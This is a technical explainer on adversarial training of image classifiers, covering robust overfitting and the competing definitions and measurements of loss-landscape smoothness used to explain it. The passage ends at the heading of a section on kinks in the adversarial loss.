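# Loss-landscape smoothness in adversarial training and whether it explains robust overfitting

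## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and three kinds of smoothness

Adversarial training (AT) teaches a neural network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs by fitting it to the most damaging nearby versions of the training examples. The network's resistance to attack on new data often peaks partway through training and then declines, even as its resistance on the training data keeps improving. Researchers call this decline robust overfitting. One possible explanation is that the loss on attacked inputs, which training minimizes, is so sharp or irregular as a function of the network's weights that low loss on the training data does not carry over to new data. Papers on this subject use "smoothness" for at least three different properties, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

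### The training objective and the attack inside it

A neural network that classifies images is a function with adjustable weights θ. For an image x with correct label y, the loss ℓ(θ; x, y) is small when the network gives y a high probability and large otherwise. Ordinary training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The trained network may classify nearly all test images correctly and still misclassify images that look almost the same as natural ones to a person. These images are called adversarial examples.

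An attacker with no limits could replace one image with another, so researchers cap the size of the perturbation δ at a budget ε. Most work on robust overfitting measures size with the ℓ∞ norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. In this setting ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale of a digital image. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others change little.

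Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. For N training images the problem is to find

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the worst perturbation of each image, and the outer minimisation is the training. The function ρ is the adversarial loss, and most of the dispute about smoothness concerns its shape.

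Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign ∇ₓℓ(θ; xᵗ, y) ).

The gradient ∇ₓℓ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the size, and α sets how far every pixel moves. The projection Π then moves any pixel outside the permitted range back into it. A common setting for ε = 8/255 is ten steps of 2/255 from a random starting point. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes a single large step. After the attack, gradient descent updates the weights as though the perturbed images were the training data.

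PGD could stop at a poor local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around the same image. The maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly equal loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Even so, a PGD estimate is only a lower bound on the true adversarial loss.

Researchers often want a stronger attack for testing. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two tuning-free versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, FAB and Square Attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four. The settings are the same for every model, which makes results easier to compare. AutoAttack measures only accuracy. *Relating Adversarially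 Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) points out that it stops as soon as it finds a misclassified version of the image, rather than maximising the loss. The paper therefore uses AutoAttack for robust error and PGD for adversarial loss.

Many of the later experiments also use a variant of AT called TRADES. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into the ordinary error on clean images and the extra error that comes from images lying too close to the decision boundary. TRADES has one term for each:

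CE(f(x), y) + β · max { KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }.

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities for the perturbed image x′ differ from those for x. The constant β sets the weight given to robustness relative to clean accuracy.

### Robust overfitting

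Rice, Wong and Kolter named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). In their main experiment, they trained a large Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, started at 0.1, and they cut it tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

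The best checkpoint is the saved model with the highest test robustness, and the last checkpoint is the final model. The drop in test robustness from best to last measures robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found a drop on every dataset they tried, though its size varied a good deal. In their figures below, "last" is an average over the final five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy (%) | Last robust accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
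|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |

The ImageNet row deserves some caution because Rice and colleagues continued training a publicly released model rather than training one from scratch. Its results varied widely between epochs, and its accuracy on clean images also fell, by 13.5 points. The CIFAR-10 result under the ℓ∞ budget is clearer, because test error on clean images fell slightly between the best and last checkpoints, from 13.9% to 13.4%, while error under attack rose.

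Ordinary training seldom behaves like this. Large networks can fit every training image and still do well on new ones, so practitioners tend to train for as long as they can, and the best checkpoint usually comes near the end. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) compare the two kinds of training in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. After 200 epochs of AT on CIFAR-10, a smaller network correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. This 41-point difference is the robust generalisation gap. They put the corresponding gap in ordinary training at under 10 points.

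The decline on CIFAR-10 began right after the learning rate fell, so Rice and colleagues tested whether the schedule was responsible. They compared the abrupt cuts with a series of small cuts over 500 epochs, a linear decrease, a cosine schedule, and a cyclic schedule that rises and then falls. Robust accuracy changed more gradually under the gentler schedules, but robust overfitting still appeared, and none of them matched the peak that followed the abrupt cut. Tuning the size of the cut raised the best robust accuracy of a smaller network from 53.3% to 54.0% but did not prevent the decline. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the decline started before any cut in runs that began at the lower rate of 0.01. A low learning rate therefore seems to matter more than when the rate is cut.

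Using a larger network does not eliminate robust overfitting either. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet raised robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% at the best checkpoint and from 48.6% to 51.2% at the last, but the drop between the two was still seven points. The size of the perturbation budget matters more. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained with budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and saw a much milder decline with the smaller budgets. They still consider the mechanism an open problem, and propose one involving features shared between classes.

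The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint from the run. Choosing it by test accuracy would leak information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. The checkpoint they chose came close to the peak test accuracy. They then trained the smaller network with a range of standard remedies for overfitting, each at its best setting.

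| Remedy (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255) | Best robust accuracy (%) | Last robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout (masking a patch of each image) | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

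For early stopping, the "last" figure comes from the checkpoint chosen using the held-out images. An appendix to the same paper gives the "last" ℓ2 figure as 48.6% instead of 44.8%, which is still well below the figure for early stopping.

Early stopping was hard to beat because the other remedies left the decline in place at weak settings, and at strong settings made the network fit the training data so poorly that training and test robustness were similarly low. Combining a penalty or an augmentation with early stopping added almost nothing, as the "best" column shows. The exception was training with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The decline then largely disappeared, but test robustness varied by almost ten points between epochs, so picking a good checkpoint still mattered.

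TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, apparently a large advance over plain AT. Rice and colleagues stopped plain AT early, tested it with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, and got 57.7%. When they let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. To improve on early stopping, which takes almost no extra work, a method therefore has to raise the robust accuracy of the best checkpoint, not just prevent the late decline. However, Wu and colleagues note that early stopping ends training when robust accuracy on the training set is about 60%, some 20 points below its level at epoch 200.

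Stutz and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, adversarial loss on test images overfits more severely than robust error does. The loss reached about 4, whereas uniform guessing among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Most of that excess came from images that the network misclassified, although the loss on correctly classified images rose too. Since flatness is a property of the loss, it could explain much of the rise in loss but less of the fall in accuracy.

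Catastrophic overfitting occurs mainly in single-step training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how robustness to multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero within a few epochs while accuracy against FGSM rises. A stronger attack reveals this failure on the training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on test images and under the same attack used in training.

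### Three properties that share a name

Flatness concerns the weights. The adversarial loss is flat at θ if a small change ν to the weights barely raises it:

ρ(θ + ν) − ρ(θ) is small whenever ‖ν‖ ≤ ξ‖θ‖,

where ξ is a small fraction. Sharpness is the opposite. The usual argument for caring about it is that the loss surface for test data differs slightly from the surface for training data. At a flat minimum a small mismatch costs little, and at a sharp one it may cost a lot.

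Gradient smoothness also concerns the weights, but limits how quickly the slope changes and leaves the height of the loss alone:

‖∇ρ(θ₁) − ∇ρ(θ₂)‖ ≤ C‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ for some constant C.

Optimisation theory relies on this condition, because a gradient step is only trustworthy if the gradient is still roughly right where the step lands.

Input-space smoothness concerns the image, with the weights held fixed:

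|ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) − ℓ(θ; x, y)| ≤ K‖δ‖ with a small constant K.

AT works on this property directly, since it penalises any perturbation within the budget that raises the loss.

A one-weight example shows that a loss can be fairly flat without having a smooth gradient. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the loss log(1 + exp(θx)) at x = 1. The attacker can move x anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and picks the upper end when θ is positive and the lower end when θ is negative. The adversarial loss is then log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)), which has a kink at θ = 0. With ε = 0.6, the slope is 0.2 just left of zero and 0.8 just right of it. The gradients at two weights on either side of zero therefore differ by about 0.6 however close the weights are, so no constant C can bound the change in gradient by C times the change in weight. Yet the loss is fairly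 flat there, since shifting θ by 0.01 changes it by less than 0.01.

A function can also be gradient-smooth but very sharp. For example, 500θ² is gradient-smooth with C = 1,000, yet moving θ from 0 to 0.1 raises it by 5. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) explain how the two properties are linked in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*. Where the loss has second derivatives, C is an upper limit on its curvature, so a small C implies low curvature everywhere, while a large C allows sharp regions but doesn't imply that training ends up in one.

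Smoothness in the input can even come at the expense of flatness in the weights. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, studied a linear classifier under an ℓ2 budget, for which the worst perturbation has an exact formula. The adversarial loss on one example becomes

log(1 + exp(−y θ·x + ε‖θ‖)).

The added term ε‖θ‖ is cone-shaped, with curvature ε/‖θ‖ in every direction perpendicular to θ. A larger budget ε therefore flattens the loss around each image but sharpens it around the weights. The theorem assumes that the loss is at its minimum for every example separately, a condition real data rarely satisfies. Experiments on two classes of handwritten digits, and then on a deep network, agreed with the theorem's conclusion.

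Kanai and colleagues derived a similar tension between input-space smoothness and gradient smoothness. Suppose the worst perturbation lies inside the budget, at a peak of the loss as a function of the image. A small change in the weights moves the peak, and a flatter peak can move further. They show that the weight gradient of the adversarial loss changes with the weights at a rate of at most A + B²/c, where A is the corresponding limit for the ordinary loss, B limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the image, and c is the smallest curvature at the peak. Flattening the loss in the input lowers c and so raises the bound. Because this is an upper bound, it shows only that gradients may become more erratic. It also assumes that the attack keeps following the same peak.

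*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) measures sharpness as the largest curvature of the loss with the adversarial examples held fixed. In networks trained on the full dataset at every step, this sharpness first rose and then gradually fell. But holding the examples fixed leaves out the sudden switches from one worst perturbation to another, which produce kinks in the loss. In the paper's linear model under an ℓ∞ budget, the adversarial loss contains ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so it has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero. A falling sharpness curve is therefore compatible with a loss that is not gradient-smooth.

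### What it would mean for smoothness to explain the drop

The claim that smoothness explains robust overfitting can be read in four ways, which call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the adversarial loss becomes less smooth as test robustness falls within a training run. Wu and colleagues reported this for flatness. This correlation alone does little to show that smoothness explains the drop in robustness, because training loss also changes steadily late in a run and would track the drop equally well.

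On a more demanding reading, smoothness predicts the drop across models. Among networks that differ in architecture, schedule or training method, the flatter ones should lose less robustness between the best and last checkpoints. A correlation between flatness and a small robust generalisation gap is weaker evidence than a correlation between flatness and high test robustness, because a useless classifier can be smooth and have no gap. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image has perfect input-space smoothness, for example, and Liu and colleagues proved that AT of a linear model has this kind of solution once the budget is large enough.

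The third reading is causal, meaning that changing smoothness changes the drop. Testing this requires an intervention, such as Wu and colleagues' adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. But an intervention rarely changes only one thing. If a flattening method also slows the fitting of the training data, it may work for the same reason early stopping does. A convincing test would compare it with a method that slows fitting equally but leaves the loss as sharp as before.

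On the strongest reading, a loss of smoothness is the only cause of robust overfitting, so the overfitting would never occur without it, and restoring smoothness would remove all of the overfitting. A network that stays flat and overfits anyway would refute this. Rice and colleagues largely stopped the decline by adding images, without any term that targets smoothness. Such a remedy counts against the strongest reading only if someone has measured the loss surface and found it no smoother, because Wu and colleagues found that training with extra unlabelled data also flattens the loss in the weights.

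## How smoothness is measured

Testing these claims requires measuring the loss surface. A network has millions of weights, so researchers examine the surface along a few directions, over a limited neighbourhood, or through its second derivatives at a single point. Each method involves choices that can make the same network look flat or sharp.

### Plots along random directions

The simplest method is to move the weights θ along a random direction d and plot the adversarial loss:

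g(α) = ρ(θ + αd).

If g barely rises as α moves away from zero, the loss is flat in that direction, but the result depends heavily on the length of d. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, using networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights in one layer of such a network by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 leaves its output unchanged. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each filter to a standard range, so the size of the filter's weights doesn't matter. A step of length 1 may therefore barely affect a network with large weights but severely disrupt one with small weights, even if the two networks classify every image identically.

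Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images and again with batches of 8,192, then plotted the ordinary loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, the small-batch solution looked sharper, although it still did better on test images. Small batches mean more updates per epoch, so weight decay had shrunk that network's weights further, and a step of the same size was larger relative to them.

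Their remedy was filter normalisation. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a layer, or one neuron in a fully connected layer. They draw d at random from a Gaussian distribution and then rescale each filter j in each layer l to match the network's own:

dₗⱼ ← dₗⱼ · ‖θₗⱼ‖ / ‖dₗⱼ‖.

With this scaling, α = 0.1 always changes a filter by a tenth of its norm. The two batch sizes looked much more similar in the normalised plots, and the sharper-looking solutions now had the higher test error.

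### Repeating the attack at every step

Plotting the adversarial loss involves a further complication, because the worst image perturbation δ* for the original weights is usually not the worst for the new ones. Reusing the old adversarial example gives only a lower bound:

ℓ(θ + αd; x + δ*(θ), y) ≤ max { ℓ(θ + αd; x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

The curve for fixed adversarial examples equals the true curve at α = 0 and lies on or below it elsewhere, so it understates any rise in the loss.

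The one-weight loss log(1 + exp(θx)) shows how large the error can be. Suppose again that the attacker can choose any x between 0.4 and 1.6. At θ = −1 the worst choice is 0.4, with a loss of 0.51. At θ = 1 the worst choice is 1.6, with a loss of 1.78, so the adversarial loss rises by 1.27. If x stays at 0.4, the loss rises by only 0.40, less than a third as much.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* generates new adversarial examples at every value of α, running PGD from a new random start each time. Wu and colleagues repeated the plots along ten random directions and got curves of nearly the same shape. Their two-dimensional plots agreed with the one-dimensional ones but took about four days per network on one graphics card instead of two hours.

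Two earlier papers had examined how flat the loss is with respect to the weights and questioned whether it mattered. Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, expected adversarial training to flatten the loss. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, generated one adversarial example for each image, and fine-tuned the network on both sets together for 200 epochs. They did this separately for FGSM, PGD and an attack that shifts the positions of pixels. In filter-normalised plots, the network trained only on clean images had the smoothest loss, and the one fine-tuned on FGSM examples had the sharpest.

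Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. Both had a clean accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10, but under attack the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0% and the adversarially trained network's to 44.7%. Their loss surfaces looked equally wide and flat in weight space but were plainly different in input space. They concluded that the weight-space surface has no obvious relationship with generalisation.

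Wu and colleagues attribute both results to the use of fixed adversarial examples, generated against the unperturbed network, which they say severely underestimates the loss. That could explain why Yu and colleagues saw no difference, since it would hide sharpness in the robust network. It explains less well why Prabhu and colleagues found adversarially trained networks to be sharper. Prabhu and colleagues also departed from standard adversarial training by keeping the adversarial examples fixed as the network learned, and they suggest that the networks may have memorised the perturbations. Neither paper compared robust networks with different robust generalisation gaps, which is the comparison relevant to robust overfitting.

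### Average-case and worst-case flatness

Judging a plot by eye is unreliable, especially when two curves differ in height as well as shape. Stutz and colleagues replaced the plots with two numbers:

average-case flatness = E[ ρ(θ + ν) ] − ρ(θ), with ν drawn at random from B,

worst-case flatness = max { ρ(θ + ν) : ν in B } − ρ(θ).

The neighbourhood B contains every weight perturbation that satisfies

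‖ν⁽ˡ⁾‖ ≤ ξ ‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖ for every layer l.

The constant ξ thus limits the change in each layer to a fraction of that layer's size. Biases count as separate layers, and the batch-normalisation parameters stay fixed. Despite the name, a lower value means a flatter loss. Stutz and colleagues average ρ over 1,000 test images here, whereas training minimises ρ averaged over training images.

The average-case value is the mean loss over ten random weight perturbations for each batch of 128 images, with a fresh 20-step PGD attack against each perturbed network. The worst-case value is the highest loss found by ten searches over both weights and images, each from a different starting point. Each search takes 20 steps, and each step moves the weights and images together in directions that raise the loss, then projects both back into their permitted ranges. Because every batch gets its own weight perturbation,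 the result is at least as large as any single perturbation could produce across all 1,000 images.

The two measures use neighbourhoods of very different sizes. For random perturbations, ξ is 0.5, so a layer can change by up to half its size. For adversarial perturbations, the paper gives ξ = 0.00075. However, *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* gives the paper's setting as 0.003, and the published values fit that figure better. In the supplement's plots for ξ = 0.00075, the worst-case values stay below about 0.5, but the published value for plain AT is 6.48.

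A quadratic approximation shows why random perturbations have to be so much larger. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of ρ with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Near a minimum, the loss rises by about ½ νᵀHν. Among perturbations of length r in a network with D weights, this gives

average rise ≈ r² · tr(H) / 2D,

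worst rise ≈ r² · λmax / 2,

where the trace tr(H) is the sum of all the eigenvalues and λmax is the largest. If a network with ten million weights had only one curved direction, the worst rise would be ten million times the average. Real networks are less extreme, but the gap is still large. Wu and colleagues found that random perturbations clearly raised the adversarial loss only when they were about as large as the weights themselves. Adversarial perturbations raised it far more at 0.5% of that size.

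At ξ = 0.5, the perturbation to each layer can be as large as half the norm of that layer's weights, and the quadratic approximation is unlikely to hold over that distance. Average-case flatness at this setting therefore describes a broad region around the trained network, and may have little to do with the curvature at the trained weights.

Both measures have to use the adversarial loss. When Stutz and colleagues computed average-case flatness on the ordinary loss, its correlation with adversarial test loss across networks was 0.27, compared with 0.85 on the adversarial loss.

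### The largest Hessian eigenvalue

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, λmax, measures sharpness at a single point and needs no choice of neighbourhood. The full Hessian of a large network is too big to store, but power iteration can find λmax without storing it. The method starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by H, calculating each product directly from gradients, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest curvature. Liu and colleagues used power iteration to estimate the top 20 eigenvalues of the adversarial loss for CIFAR-10 networks trained with different budgets.

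Averaging over images can hide differences in curvature between them. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) examined the Hessian before and after several kinds of adversarial training. The top 20 eigenvalues of the total Hessian were positive, as expected near a minimum, but those of the Hessian for individual images were not necessarily positive.

Smoothness is harder to measure for the adversarial loss because the worst perturbation changes with the weights. This does not affect the gradient if there is only one worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues justify the usual training step with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of the maximum then equals the gradient of the loss with that perturbation held fixed. The theorem covers only first derivatives. Holding the examples fixed when computing the Hessian, as Feng and Paudice did, omits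 part of the curvature.

A simple function shows how much can go missing. Let the loss be

ℓ(θ, δ) = θδ − cδ²/2,

with a positive constant c and a budget large enough that the attacker can reach the peak at δ = θ/c. The adversarial loss is then θ²/2c. Its slope is θ/c, which is also the slope of ℓ with δ held at θ/c, as Danskin's theorem promises. But with δ fixed, ℓ is a straight line in θ and has no curvature at all, while the adversarial loss has curvature 1/c. If c = 0.1, the fixed-example Hessian is 0 and the correct value is 10.

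The same thing happens in a network whenever the worst perturbation lies at a smooth peak inside the budget, the case for which Kanai and colleagues derived their bound. Writing H with subscripts for the second derivatives of ℓ, and substituting their formula for the movement of the peak into the derivative of the gradient, gives

∇²ρ = Hθθ − Hθδ Hδδ⁻¹ Hδθ.

The fixed-example calculation keeps only Hθθ. At a peak Hδδ is negative, so the missing term can only add curvature.

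Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst perturbation often sits at a corner of the permitted region, and a second derivative at a single point cannot capture a sudden switch to another corner. Liu and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing the perturbations that PGD generated at nearby weights. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The perturbations remained very similar along random directions, where the robust error stayed constant, but were much less similar along directions where the loss was sharp.

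The top eigenvalue also depends on how the network was trained. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) reports much higher top eigenvalues after AT than after ordinary training, especially at low learning rates. In its analysis, stable training caps these eigenvalues in inverse proportion to the learning rate, so a tenfold cut in the rate raises the cap tenfold. Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 tends to begin after such a cut, so a rise in the eigenvalue at that point could be partly due to the learning-rate schedule. The paper also argues that AT can't produce a network that is flat in every direction, because making the loss less sensitive to the image requires a few large eigenvalues. If so, a large λmax is partly a consequence of robustness and does not by itself indicate overfitting.

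### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection to most measures of flatness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They showed that a trained network can be made to look arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions.

Two weights are enough to see the problem. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so that only the product ab affects the output, and suppose the loss is

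L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs represent the same function. At each of these minima, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b².

| Weights (a, b) | Product ab | Largest eigenvalue | Loss after adding 0.1 to b | Loss after raising both weights by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100.01 | 0.5 | 0.022 |
| (100, 0.01) | 1 | 10,000.0001 | 50 | 0.022 |

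The third network is 5,000 times as sharp as the first when measured by the eigenvalue, but it generalises equally well because it gives the same output as the first for every input.

Dinh and colleagues proved the general version for networks with ReLU units. Multiplying one layer by a positive number α and dividing the next by α leaves the function unchanged, but divides the second derivatives for the first layer by α² and multiplies those for the second by α². At any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, the choice of α can therefore make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. The objection also applies to the largest rise in loss within a ball of fixed radius. Once rescaling has made a layer's weights small enough, the ball includes the point where they are all zero, and at that point the network gives the same output for every image.

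In the two-weight example, rescaling can raise the eigenvalue without limit but can't lower it below 2, its value at a = b = 1. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves a similar lower bound for networks made of linear layers, and finds that sharpness can grow without limit if one layer's weights are small enough. Normalisation removes the lower limit too. Dinh and colleagues show that if the network divides a weight vector by its length before using it, every minimum has both an infinitely sharp and an infinitely flat equivalent.

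Stutz and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. They multiplied all its convolutional weights and biases by 2 or 0.5, and batch normalisation cancelled the change. In the supplementary material, they compute the eigenvalues on the ordinary loss, without adversarial examples, but the same point about scale applies to the adversarial loss.

| Network | Robust error, AutoAttack (%) | Largest eigenvalue | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
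|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.8 | 1,990 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weights × 2 | 62.8 | 505 | 1.27 | 6.49 |
| Weights × 0.5 | 62.8 | 7,936 | 1.36 | 6.50 |

Each time the weights changed by a factor of two, the eigenvalue changed by a factor of almost exactly four, as expected. The two flatness measures hardly changed, and Stutz and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to random sampling.

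Relative neighbourhoods give this stability because they rescale along with the network. Multiplying layer l by α changes the permitted perturbation for that layer from ξ‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖ to ξ‖αθ⁽ˡ⁾‖. The perturbed versions of the original and rescaled networks then pair up one to one, with both networks in each pair computing the same function, so the average and maximum loss are the same over both neighbourhoods. In the last column of the two-weight table, for example, raising both weights by 10% always gives a product of 1.21.

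Limiting each layer's perturbation to a fraction ξ of the layer's norm accounts for the rescaling of whole layers, but not of individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two weights, both equal to 1, that feed different neurons. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing that neuron's outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But the layer's norm rises from 1.41 to 10.05, so with ξ = 0.1 the second weight can now change by about 1 instead of 0.14, enough to reduce it to zero. Filter normalisation avoids this problem when batch normalisation follows each filter, because it scales each filter separately. *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a finer alternative, adaptive sharpness, which scales perturbations by the norm of each convolutional filter and by the size of each remaining weight. Relative sharpness is based on multiplying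 curvature by the squared weight norm.

Dinh and colleagues also raised a broader problem that none of these corrections solves. A researcher could describe the same networks in different coordinates that stretch some regions of weight space and compress others, turning sharp minima into flat ones. Relative measures are a reasonable convention for networks with the same kinds of layers, but the flatness they measure still depends on the choice of coordinates as well as the function the network computes.

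Measures of input-space smoothness have a milder version of this problem. Yu and colleagues measured the gradient of a network's confidence with respect to the image on handwritten digits. The sum of its absolute values averaged about 50 for a robust network and about 500 for an ordinary one. But Dinh and colleagues note that preprocessing, such as standardising the pixel values, changes these gradients. The rise in loss within a fixed pixel budget doesn't depend on preprocessing in this way, because the budget applies to the original image.

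### What the measures leave open

There is no fixed rule for choosing the perturbation size, ξ. Stutz and colleagues tried several values and found that small ones gave changes in flatness that were hard to distinguish from the normal fluctuations of training, while large ones soon made the worst-case loss unreasonably high. Average-case flatness ranged up to about 0.4 across their networks at ξ = 0.25 and up to about 20 at ξ = 1, so values from papers with different settings aren't comparable. The type of normalisation also matters. In their plots of the same network, the average perturbation had a length of 33.1 with layer-wise normalisation and 21.5 with filter-wise, which makes the filter-wise plots look flatter.

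Worst-case flatness also varies between training runs. When Stutz and colleagues repeated plain adversarial training with the same settings, the value fell from 6.49 to 5.1. Small differences between methods therefore mean little unless someone has repeated the training.

The choice of images affects what a measurement can explain. Wu and colleagues plot the loss on training images, which fits the usual argument that a flat training loss carries over to new data. Stutz and colleagues mainly use test images. The same factors may affect both flatness on test images and test loss, so a link between the two is less informative. Stutz and colleagues also repeated the average-case measurement on training images and found that it still predicted adversarial test loss, though less closely.

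Researchers also treat the height of the loss differently. Stutz and colleagues subtract the loss at the centre, Liu and colleagues also report eigenvalues divided by the average adversarial loss, and one of the measures that Dinh and colleagues criticise divides the rise in loss by one plus the loss. The ranking of networks can depend on which method is used, and none guarantees that a flat network performs well. For example, a network whose weights are all zero has a relative neighbourhood of radius zero, so it would be perfectly flat by both of Stutz and colleagues' measures, even though its predictions are no better than chance.

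Subtracting the central loss doesn't remove the effect of confidence either. Doubling the weights and biases in a classifier's final layer doubles all its class scores, so it still picks the same class for every image. But on an image it confidently misclassifies, the cross-entropy loss roughly doubles, and so does the change in that loss under a given relative perturbation. The network now counts as sharper only because it is more confident. This matters for robust overfitting, where much of the rise in adversarial loss comes from images the network gets wrong.

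The measures can also give conflicting results for the same networks. The table below gives values from Stutz and colleagues for several variants of AT. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat minima. Self-supervision adds the task of predicting an image's rotation, and label smoothing makes the training labels slightly less certain. The eigenvalues again come from the ordinary loss.

| Training method | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Largest eigenvalue |
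|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 1.21 | 6.48 | 1,990 |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 2.72 | 2,484 |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 2.25 | 947 |
| AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 1,200 |
| Self-supervision | 0.33 | 2.63 | 389 |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 | 5,773 |

Entropy-SGD is the flattest of the six by both flatness measures but the sharpest by the eigenvalue. Some of this conflict may come from the scale of the weights, and some from using the ordinary loss.

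In the plots by Stutz and colleagues, AWP looks flat along random directions but particularly sharp along adversarial ones. Yet its worst-case value is less than half that of plain AT. The plots extend to changes of 2.5% in each layer, about eight times the 0.3% that seems to underlie the published values. AWP may therefore flatten the loss close to the solution and leave it steep further out. Distance is probably not the whole explanation, because AWP was also an outlier in the smallest neighbourhood they tested, where ξ was 0.00075. Whether AWP finds flatter solutions thus depends on the directions and distances a researcher measures.

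## Theory: kinks in the adversarial loss and unstable training

Flatness describes the loss surface around a trained network. A separate line of theory concerns gradient smoothness and how the attack changes the surface during training. Taking the worst input for each setting of the weights can put kinks in an otherwise smooth loss, which can make the outcome of training more sensitive to individual examples. If that sensitivity builds up over a run, it could explain why test robustness declines late in training.

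### How the maximum creates kinks

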